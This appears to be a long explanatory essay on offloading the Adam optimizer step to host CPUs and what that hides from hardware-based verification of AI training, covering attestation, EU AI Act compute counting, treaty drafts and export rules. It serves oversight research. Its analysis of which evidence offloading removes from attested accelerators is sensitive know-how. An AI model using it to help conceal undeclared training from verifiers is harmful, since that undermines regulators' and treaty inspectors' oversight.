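# Running the optimizer step on host CPUs: what it hides from verification of AI training, and what it costs

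## The optimizer step and what an attested accelerator can vouch for

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs improve. For large models, most of this work runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as data-center GPUs. Every server also contains general-purpose processors, the host CPUs, which have their own memory and send work to the accelerators. Under several proposals for overseeing AI development, the accelerators would supply evidence of what a data center is doing. A verifier would check whether the operator, who runs the data center, follows the rules. The verifier would request from each chip an attestation, a signed statement of the chip's identity, firmware and configuration that can be checked remotely.

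After the accelerators compute how the error depends on each weight, a much lighter calculation called the optimizer step uses the result to update the weights. This step does not need an accelerator. *ZeRO-Offload*, a feature of Microsoft's open-source training library DeepSpeed, runs it on the host CPU and keeps the step's working memory there too. When the step runs on the CPU, a verifier that can vouch only for the accelerators cannot vouch for the weight update.

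The answer starts with what happens in a single training step, and where.

### One training step, in order

In the forward pass of each training step, an accelerator runs its share of a batch of examples through the network and measures the error by comparing the output with the correct answer. It stores the intermediate results, called activations, for use in the backward pass. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which contains one number per weight giving the direction and size of the error's slope.

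Large training runs split each batch across many chips. In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the weights and computes a gradient from different examples. The chips must average these gradients before updating the weights, or the copies would drift apart. They usually do this with an all-reduce, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) defines as summing a set of numbers across devices and giving the result to all of them. When N chips pass data around a ring, each sends and receives 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient at every step, which is close to twice the gradient's size when there are hundreds of chips.

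The optimizer step then combines the averaged gradient with some stored history to produce new weights, which must be where the next forward pass can use them. An optimizer running on the accelerator writes them to the chip's own memory, but if it runs on the host CPU, the gradients must first be sent from the accelerator to the host and the new weights sent back.

Serving a model to users involves only the forward pass. The weights stay the same until the operator loads another version, and there are no gradients to compute or average and no history of them to store. Moving the optimizer step to the host makes the accelerator's work look more like serving in one respect, because the chip no longer calculates new weights. But the accelerator still runs the backward pass, and the weights still change after every batch.

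### Adam, with one weight worked through

The standard example of an optimizer is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced as a method needing only gradients and little memory. For each weight, at step number t, it does the following:

1. mₜ = β₁ · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) · gₜ
2. vₜ = β₂ · vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) · gₜ²
3. m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
4. θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

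Here θ is the weight, g is its gradient, and m and v are running averages of past gradients and of their squares. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly older gradients lose weight in the two averages; Kingma and Ba suggest 0.9 and 0.999. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the early steps, and line 3 corrects for this. The step size α, also called the learning rate, has a suggested value of 0.001, and the constant ε (10⁻⁸) prevents division by zero.

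For a weight of 0.5 whose first gradient is 0.2, m₁ = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and v₁ = 0.001 × 0.04 = 0.00004. The corrections give m̂₁ = 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2 and v̂₁ = 0.00004 / 0.001 = 0.04, whose square root is 0.2. The weight falls by 0.001 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.001, to 0.499. A first gradient of 0.02 or 20 would have changed it by almost the same amount, because Adam divides out the gradient's scale.

Suppose the gradient at the second step is −0.1. Simple gradient descent, which steps against the current slope, would now raise the weight. Adam computes m₂ = 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 and v₂ ≈ 0.00005, which become 0.0421 and 0.0250 after correction. The weight falls again, by about 0.00027, to 0.49873. So a party who has the gradient but not m and v cannot tell whether the weight will rise or fall. The optimizer state consists of these two averages, usually stored with a high-precision copy of the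 weight.

Adam's operations are all element-wise, updating each weight from its own gradient and two averages without using data from other weights. This makes the calculation easy to split up and run on a different kind of processor.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Moving the optimizer step to host CPUs also moves the optimizer state off the accelerator, and that state takes up far more memory than the model does in use.

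Developers usually train in mixed precision. The forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers, which accelerators process quickly, while the update uses 32-bit numbers because rounding to 16 bits can erase small changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 guide to language-model systems, gives typical learning rates of 0.0001 down to 0.00001. At 0.0001, the first step in the example above would take the weight from 0.5 to 0.4999. The nearest values in the standard 16-bit format are 0.5 and roughly 0.49976, so the result rounds back to 0.5 and the weight doesn't change. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) found that applying updates directly to 16-bit weights reduced one model's accuracy by 80% in relative terms, while applying them to a 32-bit "master" copy matched training done wholly in 32 bits.

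In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) added up the memory this requires for each parameter with Adam. A 16-bit value takes two bytes, and a 32-bit value takes four.

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit, for the forward and backward passes | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| High-precision copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of gradients (m), 32-bit | 4 |
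| Running average of squared gradients (v), 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The last three entries, which take up 12 of the 16 bytes, are the optimizer state. GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, needs 24 GB in total, of which the 16-bit weights take up 3 GB. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 terabytes.

Even when the optimizer runs on the accelerator, a verifier would face at least three problems in concluding that a chip is probably training because it holds eight times as much data as the model's weights.

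First, the optimizer state is often divided among many chips. The main idea of *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari et al.) is that no chip needs to keep a full copy. Its worked example is a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips. When every chip keeps a full copy, each holds 120 GB, of which 90 GB is optimizer state. Dividing that state among the chips reduces the total on each to about 31 GB, including only 1.4 GB of optimizer state.

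Second, the 16 bytes are a convention, and current models depart from it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept Adam's two averages in 16 bits, which halved their size, but kept the gradients in 32 bits. *M+Adam* (2026) lists a variant that has no 32-bit copy and needs 8 bytes per parameter, including the gradient. This variant rounds each new weight up or down at random, so that small updates survive on average.

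Some developers have largely stopped using Adam. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using an optimizer called Muon for most of the model and a form of Adam for a few parts, such as the embedding module, which turns tokens into numbers. Muon stores one running average where Adam stores two, so at 32-bit precision the 12 bytes would fall to 8. For the successor model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes replacing Adam on the embedding tables as well, because Adam's state for some newly added tables would have taken too much memory. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and, in DeepSeek's version, runs ten rounds of matrix multiplication on it, so the step is no longer element-wise and is less suited to a CPU.

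Third, other data also takes up accelerator memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that activations for the same 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 take about 60 GB with a batch of 32 sequences of a thousand tokens each, or about 8 GB if the chip discards most of them and recomputes them during the backward pass. Activations kept for a backward pass are a sign of training, and they stay on the accelerator wherever the optimizer runs. But a verifier who sees only total memory use cannot distinguish them from, for example, the stored context of users' conversations on a chip that is serving a model.

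### What attestation proves

Everything so far concerns what an accelerator does and holds. What it can prove to an outsider is a good deal less. NVIDIA, which makes most AI accelerators, presents attestation as proof that its hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this works on the H100, a widely used data-center GPU:

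- During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip.
- When the chip starts, it combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its reports.
- The verifier checks a chain of certificates leading back to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
- The verifier then requests the report. It contains 64 records, each with a hash (a short fingerprint) of some component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, plus a block identifying the driver and firmware versions.
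- Finally the verifier compares the fingerprints with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

The verifier can read the outcome as a set of true-or-false claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes claims about whether the driver and firmware reference files have valid signatures and whether the service recognizes the chip's architecture.

These checks don't identify the calculation an accelerator is running. A genuine H100 with approved firmware should pass whether it is training a model, serving one or simulating the weather. NVIDIA's *RIM Introduction*, which describes the reference values, includes "runtime / dynamic states" among the things measured. These states must concern the device's own condition, because the check compares measurements with values published in advance, and a measurement that depended on the customer's program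 would fail whenever the customer ran something new.

The verifier can't rely on the H100's activity counters instead, because a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress them, and the chip has no sealed log of its use (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, power, and traffic over both the link between GPUs and the PCIe link to the CPU. Manufacturers built these counters for debugging, where it doesn't matter if the user clears them.

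*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes secure meters to fill the gap. These would count arithmetic operations, memory transfers and data leaving the chip. The user could not reset them at will, and the chip would sign the readings. They would register offloading indirectly, because outgoing gradients would add to the count of data leaving the chip. Ansari rates on-chip metering as still requiring research and development, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to build, then another four years before enough chips have it.

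From here on, an "attested accelerator" is one whose attestation the verifier trusts. The verifier also trusts any usage records that the accelerator's hardware protects. Today's chips offer attestation, but protected usage records are mostly still a proposal, so any argument that relies on them is about future hardware.

NVIDIA also built GPU attestation for a different purpose, confidential computing, which shields a customer's data from the owner of the machine. In the design Gu and colleagues describe, the software that requests the report runs inside the customer's own protected virtual machine, and the assumed attacker is the host. In AI governance, the verifier may distrust both the host and the customer, which are often the same company.

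### Why host CPUs usually fall outside

The main argument for exempting CPUs from monitoring is proportionality. O'Gara and colleagues argue that monitoring should cover only the highest-risk hardware, and suggest exempting non-AI chips and some gaming GPUs to protect privacy. They cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule that covered CPUs could affect almost anyone with a computer, rather than just the few large companies that use those chips. Exempting CPUs also matters little if the goal is to count operations, since the accelerators perform nearly all of them.

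This is a policy choice, and the technical obstacles are smaller than one might expect because host CPUs can already produce attestations. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's confidential computing requires a protected virtual machine on the CPU, using Intel's or AMD's equivalent technology. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party checks signed reports from the Intel CPU and the GPU together on Blackwell servers. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across all of it.

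Attesting the CPU would close only part of the gap. Unlike the GPU report, a CPU report includes a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine started with. If a verifier has inspected that software and knows it contains no optimizer, a matching fingerprint is real evidence that the CPU is not running one. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, notes that the fingerprint only identifies a set of bytes and does not prove that the code behaves as its vendor promises or that it stayed the same after launch. The verifier would also need to know that the approved software cannot load other programs later, which is hard to establish for a general-purpose server. The protection also makes oversight harder by encrypting the link between CPU and GPU. An outside monitor on that link could measure how much data crosses it but could not tell whether the data are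 gradients.

### Declared and undeclared runs

How much the missing optimizer step matters depends on what the verifier is trying to establish. Ansari observes that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none has an independent technical way to confirm that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed all the relevant runs. Moving the optimizer to host CPUs affects checks on accuracy differently from checks on disclosure.

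When an operator declares a training run, it tells the verifier which model it trained, on which chips and with how much computation, and the verifier checks these claims. The operator has to cooperate to be believed, so the verifier can ask for things the accelerators do not supply, including saved weights and optimizer state. It then matters much less where the update runs, because the arithmetic is the same on any processor. Anyone given the weight 0.499, the averages 0.02 and 0.00004, the step number, the settings and the new gradient of −0.1 will compute a new weight of 0.49873, apart from rounding. However, the verifier loses an unbroken hardware record when the update runs on a host CPU. An attested accelerator might one day sign the gradient it produced and the weights it received, but an unattested CPU turns one into the other at every step, so the verifier has to check the update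 by recomputing it.

An undeclared run leaves the verifier nothing to recompute. The operator describes the chips as serving a model, doing scientific work or standing idle, and the verifier has to notice that the description is false. To do so, the verifier needs workload classification, which means deciding from power, memory use, network traffic or other evidence whether a chip is training. The verifier also needs to know about every relevant chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator could report selectively if the verifier does not know which devices belong to a cluster.

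For this task, optimizer offloading removes evidence, because the optimizer state is no longer in the accelerator's memory and the update is no longer among its calculations. A detection method that depended on either would fail without warning. The backward pass, the averaging of gradients between chips and the regular arrival of new weights can still be detected. O'Gara and colleagues suggest recognizing frontier-scale training by the number of accelerators, steady throughput near the peak and the communication patterns of parallel training, none of which is the optimizer step itself.

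## What laws and draft treaties count as training

Whether an operator has to declare a run depends on what the applicable rule counts as training. None of the main texts that define training or count its compute depends on which processor updates the weights, though several depend on weights being updated. A rule that defined training as updating weights on an accelerator would not cover a run with its optimizer on host CPUs. Rules that regulate chips rather than training have to be considered separately.

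### The European Commission's two counts

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that release general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which operations count toward the total. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

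The European Commission uses a cumulative count of compute to decide whether a model poses systemic risk, and a narrower count for ordinary models. The narrower count, the total compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", matters mainly at a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

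Of all the legal wording on training, the phrase "directly contributing" is tied most closely to the optimizer step. Under any sensible reading, computing a gradient that goes into an update contributes directly to that update, so the forward and backward passes count even though they only supply the optimizer's input. A stricter reading that covered only the optimizer's own arithmetic would contradict the Commission's own formulas, which count the passes and leave the optimizer out. The phrase also doesn't mention hardware, so the optimizer's arithmetic counts on a host CPU just as it would on an accelerator.

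The cumulative count is broader. As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, particularly any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

| Compute spent on | In the cumulative count? |
|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes in pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| The optimizer step, on any processor | Yes |
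| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learned | No |
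| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

The third row shows that the cumulative count includes compute that involves no optimizer step. Generating synthetic data takes only forward passes, which don't change the model's weights. Yet if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training passes and 2 × 10²⁴ on generating private synthetic data. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ puts the model over the systemic-risk threshold, but the data generation that pushes it over looks exactly like serving. A verifier who searched for optimizer steps would miss it no matter where the optimizer ran.

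### Estimating the total

Providers may use any method if, in their best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, but they must document their assumptions. The European Commission describes two common methods, and moving the optimizer to the host has almost no effect on either.

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of "GPUs or other hardware units", L is how long they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

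Suppose the same run had used host CPUs for the optimizer step and taken 25% longer (an illustrative figure) because the GPUs had to wait. GPU-hours would rise to 462,500, but utilization would fall to 40%, so their product would be the same. A provider that carelessly kept the assumed 50% would report about 8.2 × 10²³. That is too high by 20% of the reported figure, which is within the margin.

A provider could also count the host CPUs as "other hardware units". Leaving them out would omit only the optimizer's arithmetic, which is a very small share of a large run's operations, far below 30%.

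The architecture-based method ignores the hardware altogether. It multiplies the number of passes by the operations in one full pass, forward and backward. For large language models that use all their parameters for every token, the Commission accepts a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (word fragments). The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. By this formula, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, a little below the threshold for a general-purpose model. The formula has no term for the optimizer, so the result is the same whether the optimizer is Adam or Muon and whether it runs on a GPU or a CPU.

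The optimizer step counts under a literal reading of the principle that any compute directly contributing to updates should be included. But in practice a provider can leave the step out entirely and still comply, because the omission is much smaller than the margin of error.

Recomputing activations causes a bigger mismatch between the legal total and the operations the hardware performs than the missing optimizer step does. If a chip discards all its activations and repeats the whole forward pass during the backward pass, it performs about 8 · P · D operations, but only 6 · P · D of them count toward the legal total. An accurate operation counter on the accelerator would then read about a third higher than that total. A verifier who compares a declared total with accelerator readings should therefore ask about recomputation well before considering the missing optimizer step.

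California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It sets no condition on which processors are used either.

### Treaty drafts that would cap training

A treaty that capped training would need a firmer definition than a disclosure law, because more would depend on it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between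 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper limit is low by current standards. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Draft treaty wording for such a halt defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, by gradient-based methods or by other search or learning methods. The definition covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and hyperparameter searches (trying out different training settings) that update parameters.

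This test depends on the optimizer step in the sense that a process that never changed a parameter would not be a training run. But "process" covers everything that contributes to the change. The accelerators compute the gradients and the host CPU applies them, and training requires both. An operator could truthfully say that its accelerators never update a weight and still be conducting a training run.

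The same treaty wording counts FLOP by the number of mathematical operations, wherever they are done. The Commission counts every operation once whatever its format, while the treaty wording uses the higher of the total in the format used and the equivalent in 16-bit operations. Optimizer arithmetic usually runs at 32 bits, so each of its operations might count double, but that would still add very little to a run's total.

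Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into AI algorithms, and the draft lists optimizers and parallelism strategies among the methods used to create frontier models. Such a treaty could regulate a new offloading technique as research before anyone used it in a training run.

### Which chips the treaty drafts cover

The treaty wording sorts hardware into several overlapping classes, and a host CPU belongs to some of them but not others.

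| Class | Test | Is a host CPU included? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computer chips | Made on a 28-nanometer manufacturing process or a more advanced one | Yes, if it is at all recent |
| AI chips | Designed primarily for AI computation; may include other hardware that operators can effectively repurpose | Normally no, but arguable |
| AI hardware | All computer hardware for training and running AIs | Yes, in a server that does either |
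| Covered chip cluster | AI chips or a networked cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s | The accelerators decide this in practice |

Under the manufacturing test, the CPUs in any modern AI data center are advanced computer chips, because server CPUs passed the 28-nanometer generation years ago. The processors in phones and laptops also qualify, so the category is too broad to use as a trigger for inspections.

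Whether host CPUs count as "AI chips" is a closer question. A host CPU that runs Adam for a large model is doing part of the training, which could be called effective repurposing. But host CPUs have always done supporting work for accelerators, such as preparing batches of data, and nobody considers them AI chips for that reason. If running an optimizer were enough, almost every server CPU would qualify. The sensible reading is that the clause is meant for hardware that can take over the heavy computation. The drafters acknowledge that an annex would have to define the class more precisely, and the question could be settled there.

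The cluster threshold is meant to count AI chips. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A cluster's capacity is the sum of its chips' TPP. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840, and sixteen H100s total about 253,440. However, the wording is loose enough that a lawyer could argue that host CPUs add to the total. It describes a networked cluster as "chips" without specifying AI chips, and it gives every supercomputer as an example, although some supercomputers have only CPUs.

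The outcome of that argument would rarely matter, because three ordinary servers with eight H100s each already amount to 24 H100s. Moving the optimizer step to the host removes none of those GPUs, so the cluster stays over the threshold. Putting the CPUs in separate machines wouldn't help an operator either. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on something together. CPUs that receive gradients and return weights are working together with the accelerators in any ordinary sense.

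Scher and colleagues use the same figure of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their agreement would forbid larger concentrations of chips outside monitored facilities. Monitoring in those facilities would first establish whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Although the definition of training covers a process on any hardware, the monitoring focuses on AI chips because they are expensive and specialized and frontier training needs thousands of them. However, the draft treaty describes chip-use verification as methods for learning what is running on "particular computer chips", a phrase broad enough to include CPUs.

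### The contrary reading: rules about listed chips

The best argument that offloading does change a run's legal position comes from export control. Export rules have traditionally applied to items such as chips and software, not to computation. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

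The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, narrows that gap. It requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so knows they will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. One stated purpose is to make it harder for them to train advanced models on US chips.

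According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data center or across several that operate as a unit. That is about 758 H100s at 15,840 TPP each. The control covers chips and equipment under entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the US control list, along with related items, software and technology. These entries are not aimed at ordinary server CPUs.

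The contrary argument is that if the law covers only listed chips, only what happens on those chips can break it. When the optimizer runs on the host, the listed chips compute gradients and an unlisted chip uses them to produce a new model. The step that makes the process training therefore happens on hardware outside the rule. The trained weights are also less exposed to the law than they might have been, because the new rule formally removes the control-list entry for AI model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025.

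The argument fails against this rule because the license requirement depends on how much capacity a data center supplies and to whom. A customer with access to 1,000 H100s is over the threshold whether it trains a model on them, serves one or leaves them idle. The Bureau's stated concern also covers the "training or running" of advanced models, so showing that the chips were only running a model would not address that concern. Entry 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain listed chips, so the CPU inside a GPU server is part of a controlled machine, even though the same CPU sold separately might not be controlled.

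The rule has one exception that depends on the workload, which exempts commercial recommender systems from the license requirement. Online retailers and social media companies use these systems to choose what to show people. Someone may therefore have to establish what kind of model the chips are used for. But developers train recommender systems too, so evidence of an optimizer step would not show whether a system is exempt.

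The argument would be much stronger against a rule that let a company have listed chips only if it did not "train" on them. A license could easily contain such a condition. If it defined training as updating parameters on the licensed chips, an offloaded run would technically comply. If it left training undefined, a court or regulator would probably look at the purpose and conclude that computing gradients for an update is training. It would be safer for the drafter to add a sentence defining training to include computing gradients that anyone uses to update a model, whatever hardware performs the update.

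### What an inspector would have to prove

So moving the update to host CPUs doesn't change whether a run legally counts as training, and it barely changes the run's counted compute. The inspector's difficulty is proving a violation. Under a cap like the one Scher and colleagues propose, the inspector must show that a process optimized a model's parameters and that it used more than the permitted number of operations.

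Running the optimizer step on host CPUs barely affects the evidence of how much computation was done. The accelerators still perform nearly all the operations, so any records of their work remain relevant.

A backward pass does not prove that parameters changed, because developers also compute gradients without changing any weights, for instance to search for inputs that get past a model's safeguards or to find out which parts of a network produced an answer. The Commission leaves red-teaming and evaluations out of its cumulative count, so the same work on an accelerator may or may not count, depending on whether someone then used the gradients to change the model. If the optimizer runs on an unattested host CPU, that change leaves no trusted record, and the inspector would have to infer it from the new weights that reach the accelerators after every batch. The new weights would be strong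 evidence, since red-teaming does not change them.

The effect of moving the optimizer step to host CPUs depends on who has to prove what. In the EU, providers have to estimate and document their own compute, and a provider that has crossed a threshold is not exempt just because its accelerators have no record of the optimizer step. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a hidden cluster of more than 16 H100s would itself be a violation, so an inspector would not need to show that anyone had trained a model on it. The missing record would matter most in a monitored facility, where the chips are legal and the operator says they are only serving existing models.

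## The arithmetic of separating the update from the gradients

Running Adam on the host CPUs removes less than a millionth of a large training run's arithmetic from the accelerators. It slows training by a larger fraction because CPUs are much slower than accelerators, but the delay can be as low as a few percent. These figures are much worse for the operator when batches are small, when the model is sparse, or when the optimizer is Muon, which several large developers now use for most of their models' weights.

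### The update's share of the operations

By the approximation that the European Commission accepts, computing the gradient for a batch of T tokens takes about 6 · P · T operations in a model with P parameters. The optimizer runs once per batch, however many tokens the batch contains, and takes k · P operations, where k depends on the optimizer. The update's share of the work is then roughly

share ≈ k / (6T)

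The number of parameters cancels out, so only the batch size and the choice of optimizer matter.

For Adam, k is 13 in the code that DeepSpeed runs on CPUs, counting a fused multiply-and-add as two operations. Updating the average of the gradients takes three operations, updating the average of their squares takes four, the square root and its correction take three, the division takes one, and changing the weight takes two. Common extras, such as scaling down unusually large gradients, add a few more, so 10 to 20 is a reasonable range. *MuonBP* (Khaled, Ozkara and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower count of 4.

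With k = 15 and a batch of 4 million tokens, Adam's share of the operations is 15 / 24,000,000, or about 6 in 10 million. With k = 4 it is about 2 in 10 million, and with k = 20 it is about 8 in 10 million. The update is too small to notice in a total of operations under any plausible way of counting. Even with a batch of 1,024 tokens, Adam's share at k = 15 is about a quarter of one percent.

Sparse models raise the share. In these models, also called mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only a few of many "expert" blocks. The gradient work depends on the parameters that a token uses, but a batch of millions of tokens uses practically all the experts, and the optimizer has to update every one of them. So the formula becomes

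share ≈ k / (6T) × (total parameters / parameters used per token)

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, according to *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025). That ratio multiplies the update's share of operations by 18, to about 11 in a million. A model with 80 billion parameters that uses 3 billion per token would have a share of about 17 in a million. Both shares are still tiny, but the same multiplier applies to the time the host CPUs need, where it matters.

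### Where ZeRO-Offload cuts the training step

An operator could in principle move other parts of training to the CPU too, but the DeepSpeed team's 2021 paper on ZeRO-Offload explains why the optimizer step is the natural part to move. It represents mixed-precision training with Adam as a graph whose nodes are either stored data, such as the weights and gradients, or calculations. Each line between nodes shows how many bytes flow along it in each training step. Dividing the work between GPU and CPU cuts this graph in two, and every line that crosses the cut is traffic between the two processors.

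The argument then has three steps.

1. **Computation.** The work in the forward and backward passes grows with both the model and the batch, while the work in the update grows only with the model. CPUs are far slower than GPUs, so both passes must stay on the GPU. The update can move.
2. **Traffic.** Training is a loop: weights produce gradients, and gradients produce new weights. Any cut through a loop crosses at least two lines, and the thinnest lines carry one 16-bit number per parameter, or 2 bytes. The minimum is therefore 4 bytes per parameter per step. To reach it, the 32-bit numbers must stay with the update that reads and writes them. The 16-bit weights must stay with the passes, which read them twice.
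3. **Memory.** This leaves only the 16-bit gradients and the update itself to place, and every option costs the same 4 bytes of traffic. The best choice is the one that frees the most GPU memory.

| 16-bit gradients stored on | Update runs on | GPU memory for model states, bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | GPU | 16 |
| CPU | GPU | 14 |
| GPU | CPU | 4 |
| CPU | CPU | 2 |

The last row is ZeRO-Offload, in which the GPU keeps only the 16-bit weights, at 2 bytes per parameter. The paper's table lists 4 bytes for this, but the eightfold saving it gives for that row implies 2. For each parameter, the GPU sends 2 bytes of gradient to the host and gets 2 bytes of new weight back.

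The DeepSpeed team calls this arrangement the unique optimum because no other cut saves more memory without adding traffic or CPU work. That is true within the graph, which uses bytes as a proxy for time. Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025) found in *SuperOffload* that on superchips, which join the CPU and GPU by a much faster link, converting numbers between 16 and 32 bits on the CPU took longer than sending the extra bytes would. They therefore convert on the GPU and send 32-bit numbers, which doubles the traffic to 8 bytes per parameter. A verifier shouldn't treat 4 bytes per parameter as a fixed signature of offloading.

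### A run with 100 billion parameters

Suppose an operator trains a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 100 billion parameters on batches of 4 million tokens. The run uses 1,024 GPUs in 128 hosts of eight. Each host splits one copy of the 16-bit weights across its GPUs, 25 GB on each, and every host works on different examples.

**Gradients.** One step takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10⁶ = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. If each GPU achieves 400 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s), about 40% of an H100's peak, the GPUs together perform about 4.1 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the forward and backward passes take 5.9 seconds. 400 TFLOP/s is not a high estimate, since PyTorch's *SuperOffload* gives up to 600 TFLOP/s for fine-tuning on a superchip with a GPU of the same generation.

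**Transfers.** At 4 bytes per parameter, 400 GB crosses between GPUs and hosts in each step. The GPUs average the gradients among themselves first, so each one transfers only its own 1/1,024 of the total, about 195 MB out and 195 MB back. Over a PCIe 4.0 link carrying 32 GB per second in each direction, the two transfers take 12 milliseconds. If all eight GPUs in a host shared one such link, the transfers would take about 0.1 seconds.

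Each host's CPUs update about 780 million parameters. DeepSpeed measured 0.22 seconds for a billion parameters on a server with two Intel CPUs, which scales to 0.17 seconds here. An estimate from memory speed is similar. For each parameter, the CPUs read 14 bytes (the gradient, the 32-bit weight and the two 32-bit averages) and write 14 (the updated weight and averages, plus a 16-bit copy of the weight for the GPU). That is 22 GB per host, which takes 0.15 seconds at the 150 GB per second that Lian and colleagues list for the CPU side of an NVIDIA A100 server.

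If the update and transfers don't overlap with GPU computation, they add about 0.18 seconds to a 5.9-second step, or 3%. In practice, some of the transfer time does overlap, because ZeRO-Offload sends gradients while the backward pass is still running. Delayed parameter updates could overlap most of the rest by letting the GPUs start the next batch with slightly old weights.

The step thus accounts for 6 in 10 million of the operations but takes 3% as long as all the others. Most of the discrepancy comes from the CPU's slower arithmetic and from memory access. At the 2.3 TFLOP/s that Lian and colleagues list for the same server's CPU, Adam's arithmetic would take each host only 5 milliseconds. The CPU spends the rest of the 0.17 seconds moving numbers in and out of memory. The host's memory bandwidth therefore matters far more than the speed of its cores to an operator who wants to offload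 Adam.

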